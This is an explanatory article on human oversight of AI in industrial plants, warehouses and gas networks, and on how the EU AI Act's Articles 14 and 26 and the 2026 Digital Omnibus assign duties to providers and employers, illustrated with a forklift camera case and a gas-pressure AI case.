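# Human oversight of AI in industrial settings: the overseer, their competence and authority, and employer liability

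## What does it mean to oversee AI in a factory or a control room?

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to watch an AI system while it runs and giving that person the means to correct or stop it. In industry this person, the overseer, may be a control-room operator in a refinery, a forklift driver or a shift supervisor in a warehouse. People have always watched over automatic machinery, but some of it now runs on software that learned its behaviour from data or simulations, and even its makers cannot always predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. European Union law also now covers the overseer's role.

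Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, the classes that carry the Act's full set of design and use duties. Plenty of industrial AI falls outside them. For high-risk systems, the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough or to miss what it fails to flag.

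Oversight differs from control, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a feedback loop to distinguish control, which keeps a process where it should be, from oversight, which checks that the control still works within set limits. An operator who turns down a burner is controlling the process, but if an AI turns it down and the operator checks whether that was right, the operator is overseeing. The overseer in this loop need not be human, and Salgado-Criado notes that standards and research favour automatic responses when a response is needed within seconds. Industrial safety engineering has long followed that principle.

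### The control room

A refinery or a gas network is too big to run by walking around it, so sensors on the pipes and vessels measure temperature, pressure, flow and level, and send the readings to a central control system. For each important quantity, the system stores a set point, which is the value the plant should maintain. If a column should run at 80 °C and the sensor reads 78 °C, a controller opens the steam valve slightly, measures again, and keeps correcting without human involvement. Operators mostly choose the set points and deal with problems the controllers can't handle.

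The operator's screens show the plant as a diagram with live values and trend lines. When a reading crosses a preset limit, an alarm sounds and a line appears in a list. The operator then has to work out the cause and act on it, perhaps by lowering a set point, switching to a spare pump or radioing a colleague outside. A single blocked pipe can set off dozens of alarms because it disturbs everything downstream.

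The automatic trip backs up all of this by bringing equipment to a safe state without human action. If the pressure in a vessel keeps rising past the alarm limit, the trip shuts off the feed or vents the vessel, whatever the operator is doing. Engineers normally give it its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the control system does not disable the trip. This separation matters a great deal once AI enters the control system, because the trip should still work if the AI is wrong and the operator misses the error. However, the trip protects only against the dangers its designers foresaw. An unplanned shutdown is also expensive and sometimes hazardous, so operators try hard to act before the trip does.

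### The factory floor

Factories have traditionally protected people by keeping them away from moving machines. According to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, production robots usually stand behind fences, doors and light barriers (beams that stop the machine when someone crosses them). This separation reduces efficiency. The barriers work even when nobody is paying attention, but an emergency stop, typically a red button within arm's reach, depends on someone noticing the danger and pressing it. The machine then stays stopped until someone deliberately resets it.

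A stop button is useful only if it brings the machine to a safe state, a condition in which the machine can stay without causing harm. For many machines, that state is standstill. But a robot arm that loses power while holding an engine block may drop it, and a conveyor that halts inside an oven may start a fire.

### Four uses of AI

Some industrial AI only gives advice. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses models at its plants in Marl and Antwerp that recommend how to run the process. According to Evonik, the project team simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. In the distillation of 1-butene, a raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules, a dashboard shows operators the most economical operating point, and the operator makes the final decision. Chemical Processing's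 *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam consumption fell by about 6% on average after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the drop.

Advice can also be a warning. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell (2025) piloted an assistant that forecast five potential events on one unit, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. That is a lot of time in a control room, but five events is a small sample. The announcement also gives no count of false forecasts, which an operator would want to know before relying on the warnings.

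Other systems adjust the process themselves, or move a robot. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents directly control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), which built the agents, trained them in a simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error, and then introduced them in three phases. In early results, use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) fell by 10% to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and operators intervened manually far less often. The agents work through the plant's existing control system, and Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the underlying safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact. (An interlock blocks an action unless conditions are safe, such as by keeping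 a valve shut while a pump is off.) A mistake by the AI should therefore trigger the same automatic protections as a mistake by an operator.

AI can also perform the safety function itself, and there may then be no other safeguard behind it. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional safeguards often restrict autonomous machines too much, whereas a machine that can recognise people need slow down only when someone is near. Fraunhofer researchers are developing such a system for robot cells and still call the safety of AI components "an open issue". On forklifts, AI person detection is already an ordinary commercial product. Linde Material Handling's *Reverse Assist Camera* page lists it as standard on the company's new counterbalanced trucks, and Linde's rival Jungheinrich now offers a similar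 system worldwide, according to Forkliftaction's *Jungheinrich to offer Arcure AI solution*.

The last use is in management, where AI assigns work, such as the next order to pick, or rates how people do it. In September 2026 Litum (2026) launched a forklift system that records near misses across a fleet and helps safety teams identify operators who need "additional attention". The source is a product launch, not a workplace report, and Litum applies the word AI to the sensing, so the comparison of operators may be ordinary statistics. Even so, the move towards using safety data to manage operators is fairly clear. Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *Hyster launches pedestrian detection event dashboard* describes a pedestrian camera whose data also feeds a log of events per truck, which managers can discuss with drivers. The camera is therefore both a safety device and a source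 of evidence about the driver. When its data is used as evidence, the harm to guard against is an unfair warning or a lost shift, and the natural overseer is a supervisor with days to consider the decision.

### Approving and monitoring

The Evonik operator approves each action, while the Fadhili operator monitors a system that acts alone, and steps in if something looks wrong. Engineers often call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" respectively. If a distracted operator does nothing, a recommendation awaiting approval isn't carried out and the plant runs as before, but an AI that acts alone keeps acting. An approver also gets a prompt for every decision, while a monitor has to notice a bad decision without one.

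Approval also has a weakness, because a person who has accepted two hundred sound recommendations may accept the next one without reading it. Article 14 mentions this kind of over-reliance, called automation bias, particularly for systems that give information or recommendations. It does not prescribe either arrangement, but requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

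Industry is moving towards monitoring. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of its models' results to the plant control system, which could turn the people who now approve those results into monitors without any change to the models. In June 2026 Honeywell demonstrated a control system at Borouge International's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi that makes automated decisions and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) presents the system partly as an answer to the retirement of experienced staff, because it could let less experienced operators run a plant as a veteran would and let each operator take on wider responsibilities. That may well work in normal operation, but when something goes wrong, it leaves the AI's mistakes to someone who has more to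 watch and less experience to judge it by.

The forklift driver fits neither description. The driver operates the truck and the camera covers the space the driver can't see, so in that sense the machine is a check on the human. But if the camera fails, only the driver can still stop the truck.

### Duties, liability and who bears them

The AI Act divides most of its obligations between two parties. The provider is the company that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority, which in industry is usually the employer. When a warehouse company buys a truck with Linde's camera, Linde is the provider and the warehouse company is the deployer. Evonik Oxeno, which built its models for its own plants, is plausibly both. Other companies can also be involved.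 Linde Material Handling's *How an AI-based Linde System is significantly improving safety levels at CEMEX* describes a site in Salzkotten, Germany, where an employee of the local dealer configured the camera settings that determine when the driver hears a warning.

Either party can face two kinds of legal consequence. A regulatory duty is an obligation that a public authority enforces through fines and other means. The authority can act without waiting for an accident, and any fine goes to the state rather than to an injured worker. Liability is the obligation to compensate a particular victim for a particular harm. A company can therefore breach its oversight duties for years without hurting anyone and owing compensation, or follow every rule and still owe compensation after an accident.

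Liability also does not depend on there being a human overseer. Salgado-Criado gives the example of an elevator that malfunctions and injures its passengers. The manufacturer, the maintenance company or even the user may bear responsibility, although no person made the decision that caused the harm. If the law can hold someone responsible without an overseer, then, according to a long-standing criticism of human oversight, a person placed beside an AI system may add little safety and mainly serve as a scapegoat for the company. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the person could have done.

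### Case A: the forklift

An article in Social Europe, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, gives a hypothetical example of a warehouse where forklifts have an AI camera that detects pedestrians, warns the driver and brakes. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, and the system fails to recognise a person, so it neither warns the driver nor brakes. The driver brakes in time, metres short of the worker. In the example, no record exists that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault. For questions of liability, the case where the driver brakes too late matters more.

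The equipment in the story is close to what employers can buy. At Salzkotten, up to 11 forklifts work in a tight space, and the camera distinguishes people from objects up to 12 metres behind the truck, with an amber and a red warning zone. The site can also set the truck to slow automatically. Hyster's camera detects pedestrians up to 16 feet (just under 5 metres) away, and its automatic slowing is optional and gradual. KION Group's *7 solutions that make the warehouse safer* mentions braking manoeuvres by the Linde camera. Where automatic slowing is optional, an employer may own a truck that detects people but only sounds a warning.

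At 10 km/h a truck covers 12 metres in a little over four seconds and 5 metres in under two. These figures roughly estimate the time to harm, which is the interval between the start of a fault and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm. The true interval is shorter because the truck needs room to stop, and shorter still if a person appears from behind boxes.

### Case B: the gas network

A gas distribution company uses AI to manage the pressure in its pipes, and a control-room operator oversees it. In the advisory version, the AI proposes pressures for the operator to accept or reject, while in the automatic version, the AI sets the pressures and the operator monitors.

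The pressure in a gas network has to be high enough to supply customers at the far ends on the coldest evening, but more gas leaks out as it rises. According to the Energy Networks Association in Britain, companies often adjust the devices that regulate pressure, called governors, only seasonally, and set them conservatively high. Adjusting them more often has been laborious. Wales & West Utilities' *Smarter Network Control* describes staff changing settings by hand every day.

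From October 2024 to March 2025, the British gas network company SGN let an AI platform automatically adjust pressures in five regions of southern England in response to demand and weather. SGN's *Smart gas grid trial delivers significant cut in methane emissions* (2025) reports that average governor pressures fell by up to 31%, with a projected 16% cut in methane leakage where the equipment is installed, and that pressure never fell below the statutory minimum. The system also predicted cold snaps, which avoided the usual surge of alarms. The trial covered only one winter, however, so it may not have tested the rare extremes for which an overseer would be needed. Inside the EU, Delgaz Grid began a trial at Resita in western Romania in May 2026, starting with remote control of set points. World Pipelines' *Utonomy successfully installs medium pressure solution at Delgaz Grid* lists an AI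 scheduler for those set points as the next phase.

Suppose the AI misjudges a cold evening and schedules too little pressure. The error may go unnoticed for hours until demand exposes it, so the operator has far longer to catch it than the forklift driver, provided the screen shows some sign of it. Stopping is harder, however, because cutting off the gas in winter does not put the network in a safe state. A whole district loses its heating, and engineers typically have to visit each home before the supply can safely return.

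## Which industrial AI systems fall under Article 14, and from when?

Article 14 does not yet apply to any industrial AI system. It will apply to some from 2 December 2027 and to others from 2 August 2028, but it will probably never apply directly to the forklift camera in Case A. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates in July 2026 and made separate arrangements for machinery.

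### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. Two of its eight areas matter most in industry: critical infrastructure, such as gas and electricity supply, and employment, which includes software that allocates tasks or monitors performance. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027.

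Annex I lists EU laws on the safety of products such as lifts, pressure equipment and machinery. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before sale. Article 14 applies to these systems from 2 August 2028.

A product can meet the assessment condition even if its manufacturer is allowed to skip assessment by an independent body. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such products remain high-risk, because the manufacturer cannot change the classification by choosing a different procedure. However,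 a product that needs outside assessment only because of, say, radio interference does not meet the condition.

The draft guidelines contain many worked examples and are the best guide to the Commission's thinking. However, they date from May 2026, before the final text of the amending regulation, so some of their reasoning may no longer hold. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, the Commission extended the consultation on them to 23 July. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to them as a draft on 12 November.

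Adding a human overseer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. For the uses in Annex III, the European Commission looks only at the system's intended purpose, which a person's involvement cannot change. A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The human role may help to show this. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

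### What counts as a safety component

Outside employment uses, whether Article 14 covers an industrial AI system depends almost entirely on whether the system is a safety component. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The 2026 regulation kept both criteria and added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks.

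The provider determines that purpose, but its sales material counts as evidence alongside the manual. KION Group advertises the Linde camera on a page about making warehouses safer, so the company would struggle to argue that the camera is only driver assistance.

The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. Without this limit, the exclusion could cover much of the AI used in process plants, since vendors often sell it as optimisation.

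The European Commission illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. An AI that tunes combustion to save energy is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. Software that only schedules heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave a room cold or raise the bill. The example predates Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b), but they lead to the same result.

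In a plant, the consequences of a wrong AI output depend largely on what other protection exists. If an independent automatic trip will shut down the vessel whatever the AI does, the provider can reasonably argue that the AI's failure endangers nobody, at least for the dangers the trip covers. The Commission's draft names system architecture and failure modes as the key evidence, and safety engineers often already have this on file.

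A provider has a weaker argument if it calls a bad output harmless because the operator will catch it. It is then relying on human oversight to avoid the rules meant to make that oversight work.

The definition also covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An optimiser whose failure could wreck a compressor without hurting anyone may therefore fall outside Article 14.

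### The separate track for machinery

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I. For products in Section B, the EU relies on the law for each product to incorporate the AI requirements. Section A includes toys and medical devices, while Section B includes cars, civil aviation and rail, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

The 2026 regulation moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so Article 14 does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The only parts of the AI Act that now apply to these systems are Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which contain amending, transitional and review provisions. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, can apply later.

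To replace the requirements lost in the move, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (binding measures that amend or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law). These will add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which is separate from Annex III of the AI Act. The new requirements must reflect the relevant parts of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 14. They must also reflect Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of that Act, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting.

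The wording gives the Commission some discretion, since the Commission has to decide which requirements are "relevant". But it must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. That is a firmer instruction than the one for civil aviation, where the EU regulation only requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this to four, so the Commission would be wise to send them the text by the beginning of April 2028. If the acts are late, Article 14 does not come back into force for machinery in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements would still apply, but without the new requirements on AI.

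Until separate machinery standards exist, a machine that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to conform to the corresponding machinery requirements.

The forklift camera in Case A probably belongs on this track. The European Commission's examples of safety components include a very similar system, which uses computer vision to detect a person in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot to prevent injury. A camera that only sounds a warning probably qualifies too, because the draft lists detecting dangerous situations as a safety function.

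The remaining issue is third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation has its own list of products that need closer scrutiny, including devices that detect people and certain safety components based on machine learning. The camera on an ordinary forklift is plausibly on that list, although the forklift itself is not.

### The missing Article 26

The delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Manufacturers will therefore have to build machines that a person can oversee, but no AI-specific rule will require employers to appoint a suitable person. Taken literally, the move also exempts these systems from the Act's general duty to support the AI literacy of staff.

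The Commission probably could not easily restore the employer's duties, although its instruction to ensure a consistent level of protection might seem to invite that. It can only add health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which concerns the design and construction of machinery, and a duty to staff a night shift with trained overseers would fit poorly there.

Workplace safety law fills part of the gap. Employers must assess risks, provide suitable equipment and train its users, whether or not the equipment contains AI. But these duties are general and do not specify an overseer with authority to override a machine.

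The manufacturer's instructions may link the two. Section 2 of the AI Act's Chapter III also covers the information providers give to deployers, including on human oversight. If the delegated acts carry this over, a forklift manual could state who should supervise the camera and what training they need. An employer who ignored those instructions would find it harder to show that the truck was safe to use.

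Article 2(11) of the Act lets Member States keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers than the Act itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to this provision. Collective agreements can also be more favourable, so a warehouse worker's protection could differ between countries or companies.

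### The dispute over the move

The case for the move is that machine builders should not have to satisfy two laws for the same safety function. Recital 42 of the European Union regulation cites the specific nature of the sector, the need for simpler rules, and possible overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. A single set of requirements is easier for a company that already takes every press or robot through a machinery assessment.

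The overlap is less obvious. Recital 37 of the same regulation says the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", and points to provisions that already let companies assess AI risks within their existing risk and quality systems. Simplicity is therefore a better argument for the move than avoiding duplication.

Workers may lose some of the AI Act's protections when its requirements are carried over into delegated acts. In the trade unions' example behind Case A, no record shows why the camera missed the worker. The delegated acts should help, because they must reflect the provisions on logging and on the manufacturer's duty to keep the logs it controls. But the employer's duty to keep logs is in Article 26, which they need not reflect. The truck may therefore record the near miss while no AI-specific rule requires the warehouse to keep the recording.

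It is too early to say whether workers will lose any protection in the design of machines, because that depends on how faithfully the Commission carries over the requirements. The text already removes the employer's duties.

### Pressure equipment and chemical plants

Only machinery moved out of Section A. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, where gas or dust could ignite, remain there, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply directly to high-risk AI in these products from 2 August 2028. The safety components in the European Commission draft include an AI system that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown, and one that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures.

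Even here Article 14 may not apply in full. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws that offer equivalent or higher protection can take precedence over the Act's requirements. It may limit Article 14, among other provisions, but not Article 26. The design rules for a pressure vessel may therefore change, but the employer's duties under Article 26 will remain. For a forklift, the design rules should reappear in another law, but the employer will no longer have those duties.

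A chemical plant as a whole is not a product under Annex I, and chemical production is not among the infrastructure sectors in Annex III. Evonik Oxeno's advisory dashboard therefore probably falls outside Article 14. An AI that acted as a safety component of the plant's pressure equipment could fall under it, even if the supplier delivered the AI as an add-on or a remote service. Otherwise the plant is subject to workplace safety law and to the EU's rules on major industrial accidents, which apply to sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances.

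An AI that adjusts a reactor may face fewer AI-specific duties than software that ranks the operators on shift, even though a runaway reaction can kill people well outside the plant.

### Gas, power and water networks

The infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission excludes oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of power stations, but includes the treatment of natural gas. An EU gas plant like Fadhili could therefore come under this entry, but an oil refinery like Port Arthur could not.

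In the Commission's reading, a system counts only if a Member State has designated the company using it as a critical entity under the EU directive on the resilience of critical entities. Two gas companies with identical software could therefore have different duties. The supplier may not know which customers are critical entities, because the guidelines do not require them to reveal their status. The Commission suggests that a critical entity can demand a compliant system in the contract.

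The draft also defines safety components more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. The AI must itself directly protect the physical integrity of the network, and the assessment should take into account any backup that would prevent the harm. For example, a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline falls outside the definition because the existing safety systems work independently of it.

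The examples from electricity control rooms are harder to reconcile. The draft treats an AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. But it excludes an AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check, and one that warns the control centre of a coming outage, because the warning only adds to the operator's options. In all three examples, the AI appears to affect the grid only through an operator. Excluding a system because an operator is involved also fits badly with the Commission's view that human involvement does not affect classification.

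The final regulation makes the narrow test harder to defend because Article 6(1b) covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, with no exception for infrastructure.

In the automatic version of Case B, an AI error could leave a district without heating or push the pressure too high. If the gas company is a critical entity, the system is therefore probably high-risk, and Articles 14 and 26 will apply directly from 2 December 2027. The system is less likely to be high-risk if separate devices keep the pressure within safe limits whatever the AI does.

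The advisory version resembles the recommendation tools that the Commission excludes, so under the draft it probably falls outside Article 14. Article 6(1b) makes this less certain, because an operator who accepts a bad recommendation passes the error directly to the network.

### AI that manages workers

The employment entry covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, and AI for decisions on promotion, dismissal and the terms of work. The European Commission gives the example of a logistics company whose AI scheduler ranks workers on punctuality, refused shifts and ratings, and assigns the most important shifts to the highest-ranked workers.

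Assigning jobs by neutral criteria, such as who is available, who is nearest or who holds a forklift permit, does not make a system high-risk. A warehouse system that sends the next order to the nearest free picker is probably not high-risk, but it becomes so if it reserves the better-paid work for the fastest pickers.

The Commission also excludes monitoring that employers use purely for safety. This exclusion could cover Litum's near-miss system and Hyster's event log, but it no longer applies once a manager uses their data to rate drivers. Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can also take on a provider's duties.

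A single forklift can therefore come under two laws. The software that rates the driver falls directly under Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027, eight months before the deadline for the machinery rules on the camera. If one AI system does both jobs, it is unclear whether the machinery exclusion also exempts it from the employment rules. The amending regulation addresses a similar overlap for Section A, but only for the assessment procedure.

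### Fixed dates and existing models

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to products. The EU postponed them mainly because the standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the other standards were still under development.

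Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear. Another postponement would therefore need new legislation.

Existing systems have a grace period. If a provider lawfully places one unit of a model on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling more units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The grace period also covers deployers, so an employer could buy such a system in 2030 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter for some municipal utilities.

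For example, Delgaz Grid's planned AI scheduler in Romania could run for years outside Article 14 if it is in service before 2 December 2027, even if it would otherwise be high-risk. But software rarely stays unchanged for that long, and the regulation does not define which updates are significant. A switch from recommending pressures to setting them automatically would probably count as significant.

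The grace period may help less with machinery, because it limits when the AI Act applies, but the new requirements for forklifts and robots will be in the Machinery Regulation. Unless the delegated acts include a similar grace period, a forklift built after they take effect may have to comply even if it is an old model.

The table shows the most likely position for new models. Where the final text leaves room for interpretation, it follows the Commission's draft.

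| System | Governing law | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift camera that detects people (Case A), or person detection in a robot cell | Machinery Regulation, with the substance of Article 14 but not Article 26 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Software that rates forklift drivers or allocates work by past behaviour | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that allocates work by availability, location or permit | Outside Article 14; workplace safety and employment law | Already applies |
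| AI that sets gas pressures automatically (Case B) | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, if the company is a critical entity and a failure would endanger people | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that recommends gas pressures to an operator (Case B) | Probably outside Article 14; workplace safety law | Already applies |
| AI safety component in pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres | AI Act, Article 26 and, unless the Commission limits it, Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
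| Optimiser in a chemical plant with an independent automatic trip | Probably outside Article 14; workplace safety and major-accident law | Already applies |

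## What must the provider build, and what must the employer do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that a person can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the employer to appoint someone able to do so. Article 13 governs the instructions that the provider gives the employer. Case B, the gas network, shows how these duties fit together. We use the version in which the AI sets the pressures and the operator monitors, and assume that the gas company is a critical entity and that the system is high-risk.

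### What Article 14 requires

The first paragraph of the text that the European Commission publishes requires providers to design the system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A weekly report on what the AI did would therefore not be enough. In a control room, the interface is mainly screens and alarms. An operator who sees only the pressures the AI has chosen, without the demand forecast behind them, has little to check them against.

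Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other design requirements. Oversight is therefore a last layer of protection, and a provider that knows its model predicts demand badly in severe frost should improve the model before relying on the operator to catch the errors. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if the manual forbids it, such as leaving the AI running while a repair crew has part of the network shut.

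Under Article 14(3), the provider can build a measure into the system, such as a limit on how far the AI may lower a pressure in one step. It can also specify a measure for the employer to carry out, such as having an operator check the schedule before every forecast frost. Either way, the provider must identify the measure before it sells the system, so the employer should not have to design its oversight from scratch. But Article 14 does not rank built-in measures above those the employer carries out, and a check by the employer's staff costs the provider less than extra engineering.

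According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the provider must verify its oversight measures within its risk and quality management and assess them in the technical documentation. An authority can therefore inspect them.

The fifth paragraph requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this applies only to remote biometric identification, so one overseer can legally be enough for a gas network.

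### The overseer's abilities in Case B

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, starting with understanding the system's capacities and limits and monitoring its operation. If the developers trained the pressure AI on a run of mild winters, the operator needs to know that. The screen should also compare predicted with measured pressure at the far ends of the network, because a growing gap there is probably the first sign that the AI's forecast for the evening is wrong.

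Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust the system too much. VDE summarises this as "prevention of automation bias", which is much stricter than the legal text. A paragraph in the manual might make operators aware of the bias, but it would hardly prevent it.

The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows a supply risk of 3%, that could mean there is a 3% chance that somebody loses gas tonight, or that 3% of customers probably will. An operator would respond very differently to each.

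The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In Case B this means setting a pressure by hand. If the AI recalculates every 15 minutes and overwrites the operator's value, the override lasts 15 minutes at most, so the system should hold a manual setting until the operator releases it.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The "system" here is the AI, so the button should stop the AI and leave the gas flowing. The network then needs a pressure setting to run at. Keeping the latest settings is the simplest design, but they may be the reason the operator pressed the button. It would usually be safer to return the governors to the conservative winter settings that gas companies used before AI, which would leak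 more gas but keep homes warm.

### What "effective" and "proportionate" leave open

Article 14 sets no measure of effective oversight, such as a share of faults that overseers must catch, a required response time, or a limit on how many systems one person may watch.

The article is better read as requiring the provider to have evidence that realistic operators, on a realistic shift, notice faults in time to act. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and a stop button can't do that if nobody presses it in time. A provider could instead read the article as a list of functions, under which it need only ensure that the screen shows the right data and the buttons work, and how well people oversee the system is the employer's concern. Without a numerical threshold, an authority will struggle to prove a breach in any but the worst cases.

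The provider must also enable the overseer's abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it may sometimes limit or omit one. That makes sense for a device that brakes a vehicle in a fraction of a second, because nobody can reverse its output before it takes effect. It would be a poor reason to omit an explanation of the gas AI's forecasts to save money, since Article 14 ties the oversight measures to risk, autonomy and context, and does not mention cost.

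A more basic objection is that the Act's model of oversight no longer fits the technology. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the oversight provisions suit AI agents badly because companies build agents to work largely without people. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. They mainly discuss software that plans and carries out long sequences of actions with outside tools. The objection is weaker in Case B, where the AI has one narrow task and the operator has hours to react. It would be stronger if the company gave the same operator twenty such systems to watch.

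The European Union regulation of July 2026 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but sets no deadline. Member States must take these guidelines into account when they set their rules on penalties, so the guidelines may have more influence than their non-binding status suggests. The European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on oversight.

### The instructions for use

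The provider hands oversight over to the employer through the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must contain, including:

- the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data
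- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output
- maintenance needs, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

For the gas AI, the instructions should state the lowest temperature at which it was tested, which sensors it depends on, what the operator should check before a frost, and how to return to manual control.

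These instructions bind the employer, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. If the manual requires an operator to review every new schedule within ten minutes, the gas company must have enough operators to do so. A provider might try to protect itself by setting demands that no control room could meet. Article 14 limits this by letting the provider assign only measures that are appropriate for the deployer to implement, though "appropriate" is again open to argument. An employer would be wise to read the instructions before signing the contract, since the instructions partly determine how many people it will need.

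If the manual only tells the employer to "monitor the system appropriately", the provider has probably breached Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires complete and clear information. The employer must still appoint a competent overseer and work out alone what that person should look for.

### What Article 26 requires of the employer

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. The overseers they appoint must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Case B, the operator must know enough about the network to doubt the AI, and must be free to switch it off without first asking a manager. Support could mean an engineer on call or a second operator on the coldest nights.

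Article 26 lets the employer organise its own resources, so the gas company can decide whether the overseer sits in the main control room or at a regional depot, as long as the oversight measures in the instructions still work.

Deployers must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control it. The gas company controls its own pressure sensors. If half the sensors in one district have failed, the AI may schedule that district's pressures using readings from elsewhere, and the company is responsible for noticing. The company probably does not control a weather forecast that the provider buys and feeds into the system.

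The company must monitor the system for as long as it uses it. If the company has reason to think that the AI may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market. During a suspension, somebody must manage the pressures by hand, possibly in winter. A company that has let its operators forget how to do this may be unable to suspend the system safely.

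After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Act's definition includes death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. One night without gas in a single district may not count as irreversible disruption, since engineers can restore the supply, but it could still qualify as a serious incident if someone fell seriously ill from the cold.

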